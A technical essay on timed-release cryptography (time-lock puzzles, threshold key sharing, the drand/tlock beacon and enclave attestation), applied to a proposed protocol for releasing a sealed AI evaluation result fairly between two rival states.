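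A chain whose exponents grow more slowly reduces the factor of two to about 1.62 but requires more messages. Boneh and Naor also proved that this kind of fairness always takes many rounds. If forging a signature takes at least 2^50 times as long as making and checking one, a protocol that keeps the disadvantage to a factor of two needs at least 50 rounds, which is a small burden for two governments.

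### From signatures to any result

In 2003, Pinkas's *Fair Secure Two-Party Computation* extended the idea from signatures to any function that two parties compute on their private inputs. It builds on Andrew Yao's method, in which one party, the constructor, turns the function into a scrambled circuit of logic gates, and the other, the evaluator, runs the circuit. The evaluator ends up with both parties' outputs and can withhold the constructor's.

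If the two exchanged timed commitments to the outputs, the evaluator could receive the constructor's commitment and stop before sending its own. It could then force the constructor's open in a few days, while the constructor would have nothing to work on. Pinkas therefore begins with commitments that take 2^80 squarings to force open, or about 38 billion years at a million squarings per second. Once each party has the other's commitment, they take turns sending hints. Each hint halves the remaining work, and the recipient can verify that it does. A party that stops early has at most a factor-of-two advantage in the remaining work.

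The constructor could still commit to random data, and most of Pinkas's paper is about guarding against this. He has the constructor prepare many copies of the circuit, each with its own commitments. The evaluator picks half the copies at random, has the constructor open them, and checks them. It then runs the other half and takes the majority answer. With 80 copies, the evaluator's chance of getting a wrong answer is at most about 1 in 30 million.

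The evaluator's commitments are harder to check, because the constructor must be sure that they match the circuit's output before it can read them. The evaluator prepares a set of commitments to 0 and to 1. The constructor inspects a random half and signs the rest blindly, so it can later recognise its own signature but cannot tell which commitment it signed. The constructor then builds the signed commitments into the circuit's outputs. When the evaluator runs the circuit, it gets the commitments that match the true result and passes them on.

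This gives each party good evidence that it holds the true result, without trusted hardware. But Pinkas considered Yao's method efficient only for small to moderate circuits. A large AI model does billions of operations for every word it generates, and the parties would have to scramble all of them 80 times.

### Quitting before seeing the result

Another approach lets a party quit only before it learns the result. Baum, David and colleagues call this output-independent abort in *CRAFT*. The subtitle of the first version, released in 2020, included the phrase "Almost Fairness from Time".

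The parties first run a secure computation that gives each of them a share of the output. All the shares together reveal the output, but any smaller number reveals nothing about it. Each party commits to its share, and the others check the commitment against the computation. Meanwhile, every party sends regular "heartbeat" messages so the others know the protocol is on schedule. Once all the parties report that they are ready, each starts a delayed opening of its commitment. The others learn almost immediately that the opening has started, but they can't read the share until later.

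This delay must be longer than the longest time a message can take to arrive, even for a cheater with unusually fast hardware. By the time State A can read State B's share, State B then knows whether State A has started to open its own. If State A hasn't, State B treats it as a cheater. The protocol works even if only one party is honest.

Aborting late is therefore equivalent to aborting early. State A can still stop the release, which is why the fairness is only "almost". Baum and colleagues also describe a version in which cheaters lose a deposit. A cheater must decide whether to quit without seeing the output, so the deposit can reflect its average gain from quitting. If the cheater could see the output first, the deposit would have to cover its maximum possible gain.

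### Copying a value without reading it

Someone who cannot read a sealed value can still use it to make a related one. In the previous section's toy puzzle, the published number 171 concealed the key 100. Anyone could copy that puzzle and change 171 to 172 to make one that conceals 101.

A timed commitment is non-malleable if nobody can turn it, while it is still sealed, into a commitment to a related value. Chvojka and Jager, in *Simple, Fast, Efficient, and Tightly-Secure Non-Malleable Non-Interactive Timed Commitments*, illustrate the danger of malleable commitments with an auction in which the last bidder takes the sealed bid that is probably the highest and turns it into a sealed bid for one unit more. The same could happen if two states each tested their own model and sealed the score before a joint announcement. State B could submit an altered copy of State A's commitment and appear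 to score one point higher without having tested anything.

Katz and colleagues gave the first construction of a non-malleable timed commitment in 2020. Their definition lets the attacker have any commitment except the target forced open immediately, because a real attacker might trick someone with a faster machine into opening commitments. An attacker who could turn the target into a related commitment could have that one opened and work out the target's message, so a scheme that meets this definition must also prevent such alteration. The committer encrypts the message twice, under two different moduli, and proves in zero knowledge that both ciphertexts contain the same message. The committer doesn't know the factors of the moduli and so has no shortcut, which means State A would have to spend about 30 days making a commitment with a 30-day lock.

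Chvojka and Jager removed this overhead in 2023 by using several linked encryptions and a simpler proof. In one version, the commitment and its proof take about 3 kilobytes, compared with about 12 megabytes for an earlier scheme with similar features. The committer sends a single message, so State B doesn't have to be online to ask questions. However, someone has to generate the shared modulus and then delete its factors.

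They also require ordinary and forced opening to give the same answer. Otherwise State A could make a commitment that opens to "pass" if State A cooperates and to "fail" if State B has to force it. State A could then wait until day 30 to choose the result.

### Proving what the lock contains

Proving that a commitment will open doesn't prove that its contents are useful. With Boneh and Naor's chain, State B could verify that 25 days of squaring will produce the committed string, but the string could be a blank page or an invented score. In *Timed Commitments Revisited*, Ambrona, Beunardeau and Toledo call this problem inherent, because a malicious party can always make a valid commitment to a meaningless message. They therefore drop the requirement to prove in advance that a commitment will open. Instead, whoever forces open a malformed one can prove afterwards that it was invalid. That may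 be good enough for a blockchain, which can penalise the offender and carry on, but State B would have lost 25 days.

But "inherent" is too strong if a computer can recognise a good message. Xin and Papadopoulos designed puzzles that come with a short proof that the solution has some stated property, such as being a valid signature. State B wants proof that the page reports how State A's model did on State B's test. To prove that in the same way, State A would have to prove every step of the model's run. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes proofs of this kind as orders of magnitude slower than its own approach, which uses enclaves.

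In their design, the enclave that runs the test also signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, test code and test data, so anyone who trusts the chip can tell which inputs produced the result. Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. Running it there cost about 22 times as much as on a graphics processor (GPU), mainly because the enclave had to use ordinary processors. This is now less of an obstacle. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the Gemini evaluations of 2026 ran in GPU enclaves.

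In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave publishes the result immediately. For a timed release, the enclave would lock the page before anything left its memory, then sign the hashes of the model, the test and the locked page. State B has already read the program and knows that it only locks the page it has just computed. State B can therefore conclude from a valid signature that the locked page contains the real result, and nobody has to prove anything about the model's run.

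The signed statement must not include a plain hash of the readable page. If it did, State B could find the scores on day one by hashing possible versions of the page until one matched, as it could with a commitment made without a random number.

State B should still request Boneh and Naor's proof from the enclave, even though attestation already implies that the lock will open. The proof relies on mathematics, so it would hold even if State A and the chip's manufacturer had forged the attestation. In that case State B would know that its month of computing would produce something, but not that the result would be the real page.

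Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes a forged result less likely but a leak more likely, because every enclave holds the secrets and an attacker needs to break only one to get them. In a timed release, a broken enclave could also reveal the page before day 30.

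## Keys that trustees publish on a set date

State B needs a month of computing to force open a puzzle or a timed commitment, and it can only estimate when it will finish. Using a trustee, meaning a person, body or server that holds a key and is supposed to release it at a set time, avoids both problems. The enclave encrypts the page, sends the ciphertext to both states and the key to the trustee, and the trustee publishes the key at noon on day 30. Either state can then decrypt the page in a moment. The weak point is the trustee, which may withhold the key for its own reasons or under pressure from a state that wants the page kept secret.

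### One holder and a promise

Eleven mathematicians used the simplest version of this method in February 2026. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their unpublished research to test whether AI systems could answer them. They had already proved the answers but wanted people to try the questions before seeing the proofs, so they uploaded the proofs in encrypted form and announced that they would release them on 13 February. Howlett (2026) reported in *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI* that the answers would be decrypted just before midnight that day, about a week after the questions appeared.

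According to United Nations University, the team had scheduled the key for release. The encryption did not enforce that schedule, so the release depended on the team keeping its promise.

The team did release the key, probably around midnight, since Abouzaid and colleagues date the release to 13 February and Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, puts it early on the 14th. Some awkward news came out with the solutions. A proof nearly identical to the one for the ninth question already existed, and an archived copy of one member's website contained a sketch of a proof for the first. The team could have hidden this by keeping the key, which would have left the encrypted files useless to everyone else. But they wanted people to trust the test, and they were already planning another, which *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes as a more formal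 benchmark. Uploading the encrypted proofs early made it hard for them to change their answers after seeing other people's attempts, but an ordinary commitment would have done that too.

In the running example, relying on a single trustee should worry at least one state. The trustee could read the page on day one if it obtained the ciphertext. It could also withhold the key on day 30, and State A would have to persuade, bribe or hack only one body to make that happen.

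### Splitting a key into shares

Secret sharing spreads both powers over several trustees. It splits a key into n shares so that any t of them, a number called the threshold, are enough to rebuild it, while t − 1 reveal nothing. May's 1993 mailing-list proposal had eight shares and a threshold of five.

The usual method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points a parabola, and so on. *Send Message to the Future* (Li, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2024) describes the general form. Whoever deals out the shares builds a polynomial of degree t − 1 whose constant term is the secret and whose other coefficients are random, then gives trustee number i the polynomial's value at i.

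Suppose the key is 100, as in the toy puzzle, and any three of five trustees should be able to rebuild it. The enclave picks two random numbers, say 30 and 5, and forms P(x) = 100 + 30x + 5x². It does all arithmetic modulo a prime, here 257.

| Trustee | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 135 | 180 | 235 | 43 | 118 |

If trustees 1, 2 and 3 publish their shares on day 30, anyone can work out the parabola's value at 0, which is 3P(1) − 3P(2) + P(3), or 405 − 540 + 235 = 100. The weights, here 3, −3 and 1, depend only on which trustees take part. For trustees 2, 3 and 4 they are 6, −8 and 3, which give 1,080 − 1,880 + 129 = −671, again 100 modulo 257.

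Trustees 1 and 2 learn nothing about the key by comparing their shares, 135 and 180. For each of the 257 possible keys, exactly one set of coefficients fits both shares, and every set is equally likely.

With a threshold of t out of n trustees, any t of them can rebuild the key early, and any n − t + 1 can block the release by staying silent. In May's proposal, five list members could have opened the message early and four could have suppressed it. Raising the threshold makes early opening harder and suppression easier, and a threshold just over half of n makes them about equally hard.

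A trustee could also publish a wrong share, which would produce a wrong key. To guard against this, the dealer can publish a hash of every share in advance. Li and colleagues point out that a dishonest dealer could then publish random hashes and make honest trustees look like cheats. Their scheme lets anyone check that the published shares rebuild the right key, even if the dealer is malicious. In an evaluation the enclave would be the dealer, so State B could also rely on attestation as evidence that the dealer is honest.

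Even so, each trustee has to keep a separate secret share for every result and remember to publish it. The trustee may also know whose result each share belongs to, so State A could ask three of the five trustees to deliberately lose their shares of one particular result.

### Agents that store nothing for their users

Rivest and colleagues designed a scheme in 1996 that does away with the storage. Each agent, as they called a trustee, publishes a new secret value at regular intervals, say at the start of every hour, and signs it. The secrets are the same for all users. To lock the page until noon on day 30, the enclave would do the following:

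1. Encrypt the page with a random key K and split K into shares, one for each agent, with whatever threshold the states have agreed on.
2. Send each agent its share and the release time. The agent encrypts the share under the secret that it will publish at that time, and returns the result with its signature.
3. Publish the encrypted page, the list of agents and the encrypted shares.

At noon on day 30, the agents publish that hour's secrets. Anyone can use them to decrypt the shares and recover K from a threshold number of shares. The agents never decrypt anything themselves, and they don't need to remember who asked for what.

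Each agent's secrets also form a chain. The agent picks a random secret for an hour far in the future and works backwards, applying a one-way function such as a hash to each secret to get the one for the hour before. Anyone who has the secret for one o'clock can hash it to get noon's secret, but nobody can go the other way. If an agent is offline at noon and comes back at one, anyone can hash its one o'clock secret to get noon's and open the page.

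Rivest and colleagues thought an agent this simple could run inside a small tamper-proof device. Anyone could set one up without consulting the other agents.

However, each agent sees its share before encrypting it, and a dishonest agent could keep a copy. An offline version avoids this. The agent makes a pair of keys for every future date, publishes all the public keys at once, and publishes each private key on its date. The enclave can then encrypt the shares itself without contacting anyone. Rivest and colleagues calculated that a 200-byte key for each day of the next fifty years would take up about 3.6 megabytes. The private keys don't form a chain, so an agent that misses a date must still publish the key for that date.

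### How tlock turns a signature into a key

The list of public keys becomes unwieldy if the releases are close together. At one key every three seconds, fifty years of keys would take up about 105 gigabytes. Identity-based encryption replaces the list with a single public key. The sender encrypts a message to a name, such as an email address, and an authority with a master secret gives the owner of that name the matching private key. If the names are dates, the authority can publish each date's private key when the date arrives. Hewlett-Packard had a "Time Vault Service" of this kind in 2002, according to *tlock*, by Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler.

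In 2023, Gailly and colleagues built their own version, tlock, on drand, a network that was already publishing suitable keys for another purpose. Drand is a beacon, a public service that publishes a fresh, unpredictable signed value at regular intervals. People use it for lotteries and for drawing random samples. Each value is a signature on the number of the current round, and tlock uses that signature as the private key for the round.

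The signatures are of a type called BLS, after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, and use points on an elliptic curve. Points can be added together, and sG means the point G added to itself until there are s copies. Computing sG is quick, but nobody knows a feasible way for an ordinary computer to recover s from it. The scheme has four steps:

1. **Setup.** The servers jointly create a master secret s, of which each holds one share, and publish the public key P = sG.
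2. **Encryption.** The sender hashes the number of a future round, ρ, to a point H(ρ). The sender then picks a secret number r, publishes U = rG, and uses r, P and H(ρ) to compute a mask that hides the message.
3. **Signing.** When the round arrives, each server multiplies H(ρ) by its share of s and sends out the result. Any threshold number of these partial signatures combine into the full signature, π = sH(ρ).
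4. **Decryption.** Anyone can compute the same mask from U and π, and remove it.

The two masks match because of a pairing, an operation e that takes two points and satisfies e(aX, bY) = e(X, Y)^(ab). The sender computes e(P, H(ρ))^r and the reader computes e(U, π). Both equal e(G, H(ρ))^(rs). The sender can compute this value because they know r, but a reader knows neither r nor s, so they have to wait for the signature.

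The five shares in the table can illustrate this if points are numbers modulo 257, G is 1 and the pairing is multiplication. Raising the pairing to the power r then means multiplying by r. The master secret is 100, so P is also 100. Suppose H(ρ) = 7 and the sender picks r = 12. The sender's mask is 12 × 100 × 7 = 8,400, or 176 modulo 257. When the round arrives, servers 1, 2 and 3 multiply their shares by 7 and get 174, 232 and 103. Combining these with the same weights as before (3, −3 and 1) gives −71, or 186 modulo 257, which matches 7 × 100 modulo 257. The reader multiplies 186 by U, which is 12, and gets the sender's mask, 176 modulo 257.

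The servers have produced the signature without rebuilding the master secret, so they can reuse their shares in the next round. In the toy version, anyone could read the secret from the public key, so the real version needs curve points.

No single server holds s at the start either. Each server generates a random secret, sends shares of it to the others, and adds up the shares it receives. The master secret is the sum of these random secrets.

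The full scheme also detects tampering. The sender derives r by hashing the message together with a random string, and encrypts both the message and the string. After decrypting them, the reader recomputes r and rejects the ciphertext if rG does not equal U.

To lock a page, the enclave needs only the network's public key and the number of a round. It can work offline, and the servers get no indication that the ciphertext exists. In practice, tlock locks a short key, which is used to encrypt the page by ordinary means. On a desktop processor, the faster of Gailly and colleagues' two programs could lock 539 keys a second and unlock 1,014.

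Kudelski Security, a company that audited tlock, found a flaw in the system and used it to lock its own report on the flaw until the start of 23 February 2023, as its *Releasing a timelocked responsible disclosure* (2023) recounts. The report was one of the first documents to go through the system. Security researchers usually give a vendor time to fix a bug before they publish it. Here the release date was fixed, so the vendor could not persuade the researchers to extend that time.

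### The League of Entropy

The servers belong to the League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and foundations that launched the beacon in 2019 and has run it in production since August 2020. Cloudflare and the Ethereum Foundation are members, according to future-drand, a page for software developers. tlock now uses a network called quicknet, which began in 2023 with 22 servers run by 18 organisations, according to drand's *Timelock Encryption*. The League's website now puts the number of organisations at 15.

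In October of that year, drand (2023) gave the threshold as 12 of the 22 servers. Any 12 servers could therefore sign future rounds early, and any 11 could block a round. Because some of the 18 organisations ran several servers, as few as eight organisations could have supplied the 12, and as few as seven could have supplied the 11.

Quicknet publishes a signature every three seconds, so a page locked for 30 days would open 864,000 rounds later. The message that its servers sign in each round depends only on the round number, so it can be known in advance. The League's original network published every 30 seconds, and each message included the signature from the round before. Nobody could encrypt a page to a round a month ahead, because the message for that round could not yet be known.

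Servers can join or leave the group without changing the public key. In a procedure called resharing, the existing servers give new shares of the same master secret to a new group, which may include some, all or none of the old servers. A page that the enclave locked before the change still opens on time. drand's *Security Model* recommends resharing often, even among the same members, because the new group does not accept partial signatures made with old shares.

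The record so far is good. Gailly and colleagues reported no interruptions between August 2020 and early 2023, and League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* showed 100% uptime for the 90 days to 28 February 2026. Both reports come from the operators, but a missing round would be hard to hide because programs all over the world fetch each signature when it is published. The future-drand page, from the second half of 2026, describes quicknet as still publishing every three seconds.

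It is less clear who will pay for it in the long run. Members run the servers for free. The Threshold Association, a Swiss non-profit in Zug, maintains the software and looks after the League. Randamu (2025), the company behind drand, announced the association's launch in May 2025. Karma, a site that tracks grants, lists maintenance and a resharing for each quarter up to the end of 2026. In *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, McClurg (2025) disclosed a bug that could have let one operator recover the master secret, and said that the project had been unable to fund rewards for finding such bugs.

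A 30-day lock requires the network to run for only another month. A lock of several years would depend as much on the network's funding as on its cryptography, because members delete their key shares when a network closes.

### Why the servers cannot pick out one result

Some networks of trustees instead decrypt each message separately. In Ferveo and Shutter, for example, users encrypt blockchain transactions to a group of servers, which decrypts them once they are in a block. Because the servers have to act on every ciphertext, they can refuse to decrypt a particular one. If the two states used such a service, State A could pressure enough operators to leave a single page undecrypted, and the service's other users might never notice.

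The League's servers sign a number without handling any ciphertexts, and the signature unlocks every message that anyone has locked to that round. To keep State A's page locked, eleven of the 22 servers would have to refuse to sign, and everyone else's messages for that round would stay locked too. Under drand's normal procedure, the whole network halts when too few servers are available and resumes only when enough of them return.

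Eleven conspiring operators could also rewrite their software to skip only the round that opens the page and then carry on signing, because Quicknet's rounds don't depend on each other. The gap would be public but would last only three seconds. The enclave can guard against this by locking extra copies of the page's key to later rounds, perhaps one for every hour of the following week. Any one of those rounds' signatures would then open the page, so the conspirators would have to skip the original round and all 168 later ones, or stop signing altogether for a week.

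An attacker could also exploit the threshold to read the page first. Suppose that State A controls one server and knocks ten others offline just before noon on day 30. That leaves twelve servers, exactly the threshold. The other eleven send State A's server their partial signatures, but it doesn't send them its own. State A can now complete the signature and read the page, while everyone else is one partial signature short. This works like a late abort, but only until one more honest server comes back and the others can sign the round without State A. The many other people who follow these signatures would also see that they had stopped.

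Li and colleagues complain that trustees have no incentive to be honest in schemes that supply keys regularly to everybody. Services that work message by message have an advantage here, because a blockchain program can pay a trustee for revealing its share of a message on time, or confiscate a deposit if it doesn't. This may be enough to keep strangers honest about small sums. It would probably be less effective on a trustee under pressure from a government, which could easily cover the lost deposit. State B would be safer with trustees that can't cheat on State A's behalf without also cheating thousands of other users.

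These arguments are about how the network works, not who runs it. Two rival states might want the same design but with servers in countries they choose.

### Sealed scores on Bittensor

People already use drand to release evaluations of AI services automatically. Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays participants for supplying AI services and other digital goods. It has many subnets, each devoted to one kind of service. In each subnet, "miners" supply the service and "validators" test and score them. The network combines the validators' scores into a consensus that determines how much each miner earns.

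The scores have to be public so that participants can see that the payments are fair. Publishing them made it easy for a validator to copy the latest consensus instead of testing anything. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* describes the remedy of keeping new scores secret until they are too old to be worth copying. When a validator submits its scores, the software encrypts them to a future drand round and records the ciphertext on the blockchain. The wait is set in units of a "tempo", typically 361 blocks or a little over an hour, and the default is one tempo. When the round arrives, the blockchain decrypts the scores and counts them.

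Earlier versions of the system relied on ordinary commitments, which validators had to open themselves. A validator could wait for others to reveal their scores, then stay silent if its own would hurt its standing. State A could carry out the same late abort with an ordinary commitment to the page. With drand, a validator has nothing left to do after submitting its scores, so it cannot hold them back.

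Despite the delay, a copier can still do well if the miners' performance hardly changes from one tempo to the next, because old scores are then nearly as good as new ones. Bittensor therefore advises the people who run subnets to keep demanding improvement from miners. The encryption also doesn't show that a validator tested anything.

Bittensor shows that automatic release can work routinely, but under much easier conditions than two states would face. A validator submits scores repeatedly, so a failed release affects only one short interval, and the money at stake is hardly enough to justify an attack on servers in several countries. The two states would wait a month for a single page, and could have a great deal to lose from its contents. State A's page also has to get out of State A's own data centre, whereas a validator's ciphertext goes onto a blockchain, and computers all over the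 world hold copies of it before anyone knows how the scores will compare.

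## Building automatic release into an enclave evaluation

A timed lock helps State B only if the locked page leaves State A's data centre. The protocol below is designed to get it out, but nobody has deployed it. It combines three published parts: the joint approval procedure of the 2026 Gemini pilot, the signed results of Schnabl and colleagues, and tlock's encryption to a future date.

### The protocol, message by message

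1. State A and State B sign an agreement that names the enclave program, the release date, the format of the page and five public logs. A public log is a record that anyone can read and add to, but from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Each state also gives the other a commitment to its secret input, which is the model for State A and the test for State B.
2. State A starts the enclave. The enclave generates one pair of keys for receiving secrets and another for signing, and sends both states an attestation that contains the two public keys.
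3. Each state checks the attestation, encrypts its input to the enclave and sends it. The enclave checks the inputs against the commitments and sends both states a signed notice that it has them.
4. Both states send signed approvals, and the enclave runs the test.
5. The enclave writes the page, pads it to a fixed length and encrypts it with a random key K. It encrypts one copy of K to State A's public key and another to State B's, then locks both copies to the release date.
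6. The enclave signs a certificate that contains the hashes of the program and the locked page, the two commitments, the release date and a note of how the run ended.
7. The enclave sends the locked page and the certificate to the five logs over encrypted connections. Each log publishes them and returns a signed receipt. Both states download copies.
8. When the enclave has receipts from at least three logs, it erases everything and shuts down.
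9. On day 30 the trustees publish the key for that date. Each state removes the timed lock, recovers K with its own private key and reads the page.

Step 5 encrypts K twice because the logs are public. Anyone can open a tlock ciphertext once the date arrives, but Gailly and colleagues point out that a sender can restrict the message to one reader by first encrypting it to that reader in the ordinary way. Either state can still publish K later if it wants others to see the page.

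The program has to contain the trustees' public key and the number of the release round. If State A could supply the public key at start-up, it could choose one whose private key it already held and read the page immediately. If the enclave calculated the round from the current date, State A could change the round by giving it the wrong date.

State B can rely on these details only if it can confirm which program is running. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that in the Gemini pilot, outsiders could inspect the source code of the enclave's operating system but could not rebuild the system exactly, because each build took private signing keys as inputs. Two rival states would probably want to fix that first.

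The certificate in step 6 has a precedent in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), where a certificate ties each output to its session, its recipients and the final status of the computation. A small gate in front of the output opens only on signals from inside the protected hardware, so the host cannot release anything by changing a status bit in its own memory.

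### Deciding before seeing the result

State A can still cut the power before the page reaches the logs, and then nobody gets a result. Once the page is on a public log, cutting the power no longer prevents its release. State A therefore has to decide before it can read the page. Until step 5, the page exists only in memory that State A cannot read, and from then until day 30 it is encrypted and State A cannot decrypt it.

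The protocol therefore replaces a late abort with an early one. Baum, David and colleagues used time-lock puzzles in *TARDIS* to build the first two-party protocol with output-independent abort, which they argue is the best that two parties can achieve on their own. States that bring in outside hosts, logs or trustees may achieve somewhat more.

Suppose, for illustration, that State A would lose 10 units from a damaging result and 4 from a suspicious power failure. If State A could read the page first, it would suppress every damaging result. If it has to decide without reading the page, its expected loss from letting the run finish is 10 times the probability of a damaging result, so it should cut the power only if that probability is above 40%. At 20%, it lets the run finish, and State B sees the result even if it is damaging.

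State A might still pick up hints from outside the enclave. If a model that is good at hacking finishes the test in two hours and a poor one takes all six, State A can guess the result from how long the test runs. The enclave should therefore run for the full six hours every time and send the same amount of data at the end.

### Why the enclave cannot simply wait

If the enclave kept the page in memory for 30 days instead of using the lock, State A would have a month in which to cut the power, perhaps after the negotiations had gone badly. When the enclave sent the page to both states on day 30, State A could also let its own copy through and block State B's.

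The host often controls the time the enclave reads as well. Processors keep time with a register called the timestamp counter. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) explains that enclaves on the first generation of Intel's SGX chips had to get the counter's value from the host's software. Enclaves on later SGX chips can read it directly, but the host can interrupt the enclave, change the counter and let the enclave resume.

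An outside time server does not solve the problem, because the host carries the messages. The usual method assumes that the request and the reply take equally long to arrive. If State A holds back the request for two hours and lets the reply through at once, the enclave calculates that its clock is an hour slow and moves it forward. A separate security chip in the same machine is not safe either, since an attacker can misconfigure one to run up to 32.5% fast, and an enclave relying on it would count off 30 days in less than 23.

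Bettinger and colleagues propose a group of enclaves on different machines that check their clocks against each other and against a time server. This works as long as more than half of the hosts are honest. An earlier protocol, Triad, also used a group, but a single compromised machine could make the honest machines' clocks jump arbitrarily far into the future. Two rival states cannot guarantee an honest majority by themselves, so they would need at least one neutral host.

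Newer enclaves have better clocks. Intel TDX, the type used in the Gemini pilot, detects when the host has shifted the counter and raises an error. But a better clock doesn't help if the owner unplugs the machine. Bettinger and colleagues assume an attacker who wants the time service to stay available, and Schnabl and colleagues exclude denial-of-service attacks. Those assumptions are reasonable for their purposes, but State A may want the enclave to go offline. With a timed lock, the enclave doesn't need a clock and can shut down on day one.

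### What trusted clocks can achieve

Pass, Shi and Tramèr worked out when clocks inside enclaves make a two-party computation fair in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* (2017). Without trusted clocks, fairness is impossible in general, even if both parties have enclaves. With trusted clocks in both enclaves, the parties can compute any function with a weaker kind of fairness, in which the honest party learns the result by time 2r if a cheater learns it by time r.

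In their protocol, both enclaves obtain the result and withhold it from their owners. Each starts with an extremely long waiting time, after which it will release the result to its owner. The enclaves then take turns sending each other acknowledgements, and each halves its waiting time whenever it receives one. If State A cuts the connection once its own enclave is scheduled to release the result on day 15, State B's enclave will release it by day 30. State A can't prevent this by switching off its own machine, because State B's enclave is in State B's building and already has the result.

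This resembles Boneh and Naor's exchange of signatures, but it uses waiting instead of squaring, so a faster computer gives no advantage. The second enclave would not need State A's model, because the first could run the test and send the page to the second over an encrypted connection before the halving began. State A could still stop the test before that transfer.

Pass and colleagues also proved that fairness is impossible in general if only one party has an enclave, even one with a trusted clock. In their proof, two parties want to exchange signatures on a contract. Suppose one party can already produce the other's signature and quits just before sending the last message. If the protocol is fair, the other party must also be able to produce a signature, so the last message was unnecessary. Repeating the argument removes every message and leaves a protocol in which the parties exchange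 signatures without communicating, which is absurd.

The argument fails with two enclaves because each removed message can lengthen a party's wait, until the wait is astronomically long. If a party has no enclave, its software can skip ahead as though the time had already passed, so the argument still works.

One enclave with a clock is enough for a fair coin toss, though. The enclave sends the result to the other party in round 3 and shows it to the host in round 4, so the host can only block the result before seeing it. If the host does, the other party tosses its own coin. State B can't replace a test score this way, so it gets no result even when the host aborts without seeing the score.

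If the states had to exchange secrets without a second enclave, they could accept a small risk of unfairness instead. Maffei (2024), in *Now you don’t see it, now you do*, describes protocols in which each party shuffles its secret among useless items and hides them with time-lock puzzles. The parties exchange items in turn, and neither can tell in time which exchange matters, so a party can quit at the right moment only by luck. *Partially-Fair Computation from Timed-Release Encryption and Oblivious Transfer* uses timed release in a similar way, keeping the difference between the two parties' chances of having the secret below any chosen value ε throughout the exchange. A smaller risk requires a longer exchange. These methods could protect a swap of keys after the test, but not the test itself.

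### When the host can predict the result

Suppose State A has run its own hacking tests and thinks there is a 90% chance that the result will be damaging. With the losses assumed above, it expects to lose 9 units if the run finishes and 4 if the power fails.

A state in this position may have no reason to take part. Groce and Katz make a similar point in *Fair Computation with Rational Players* about an earlier impossibility result for self-interested parties. In the setting that result assumed, the parties had no incentive to compute the function even in an ideal world with guaranteed fairness. State A may still sign the agreement, because refusing openly would look bad, and then arrange a power failure.

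The most direct remedy is to put the machine in a neutral country, so that State A can no longer turn it off. But State A then has to send its encrypted model abroad, where the host could attack the hardware, and both states have to trust the host to stay neutral. State A might still persuade the host to stage a power failure.

Alternatively, State A and a neutral country could each run the whole test, and either result would be enough. State A would then have to stop both machines. This roughly doubles the computing and makes a leak more likely. The two scores may also differ slightly if the model's answers are partly random, so the states should agree in advance how to treat two valid pages. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing costs, and a third party would mean more agreements and more review. They also expect the largest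 models to need clusters of secure machines, which would make duplication expensive.

A cheaper option is for the agreement to require a new run within a week of a power failure and treat a second failure as a damaging result. If State A then loses the same 10 units from a failure as from the result it fears, it gains nothing by arranging one. But State A would suffer the same loss from a genuine fault, and State B would have a reason to sabotage State A's electricity supply. It would be safer to apply the rule only to a machine that neither state can easily reach.

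### When the host keeps the only copy

If step 7 sent the locked page directly to the two states instead of to public logs, State A could let its own copy through, block State B's and blame a network fault. When the trustees published the key on day 30, State A could open its copy and decide whether to share it, but State B would have no copy to open. The timed lock would delay the late abort by a month but not prevent it.

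Signed receipts can help, but whoever receives the page first has an advantage. If the enclave sent State B's copy first and released State A's only after State B signed a receipt, State B could keep its copy, refuse to sign and read the page alone on day 30. Sending the page to a public log avoids this, because both states can download it as soon as the log publishes it. State A cannot copy the page in transit because the connection to the log is encrypted.

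State A could still cheat with the help of one corrupt log. It would block the connections to the other four logs and let the page through to the corrupt one, which would pass it to State A without publishing it. Adding more logs doesn't help, because State A needs only one corrupt log.

*Fairness in an Unfair World*, a 2017 paper by Choudhuri, Green and colleagues, offers a stronger remedy, a protocol that makes the exchange completely fair. The parties compute an encrypted output that nobody can decrypt without proof that a "release token" is on a public bulletin board. Each party holds a secret share of the token. A party that quits before the parties swap shares cannot post the token, so it cannot read the output. After the swap, either party can post the token, but this makes both the token and the proof public, so the other party can decrypt the output too.

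One version enforces the condition with witness encryption, which only someone who can prove a stated fact can decrypt. Choudhuri and colleagues consider existing forms too inefficient for practical use. In the other version, each party has an enclave that checks the proof and then decrypts, which took about 0.04 seconds in the prototype.

To adapt the second version, each state could run a small "reader" enclave. In step 5, the test enclave would encrypt the copies of K to the readers' keys instead of the states' own. A reader would release K only if its owner supplied receipts from three of the five logs. As long as no more than two logs are corrupt, State A cannot collect three receipts unless an honest log has published the page. State B can then take the page from that log, submit it to the other honest logs and collect three receipts too.

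This adds two machines that have to keep their keys safe for a month, during which each state can attack the reader in its own building. If State A succeeded, it could again open a page that State B had never received, but not before day 30, because the timed lock doesn't depend on the readers. The fairness mechanism of Choudhuri and colleagues is similarly separate from the rest of their protocol, so the parties' inputs remain secret even if it fails.

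The choice of board matters too. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest using the public logs in which certificate authorities record the certificates they issue to websites. A party would put the token in a request for a free certificate, and the authority would log it. Their prototype used Bitcoin instead, and accepted six consecutive blocks of transactions as proof of posting. Forging one block cost about $28,000 in lost mining income at July 2017 prices, so six would have cost about $168,000, which a government could easily afford. They propose using a clock in the enclave to limit the forger's time, but that brings back the problem of untrustworthy clocks, which logs that sign their receipts avoid.

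Their protocol also needs a cut-off, after which a new post no longer unlocks anything. Otherwise a party could wait until the others had stopped watching the board and then post the token. For the two states, a cut-off a few days after the test would leave enough time to deal with an ordinary network fault, and State B would have to watch the logs until then.

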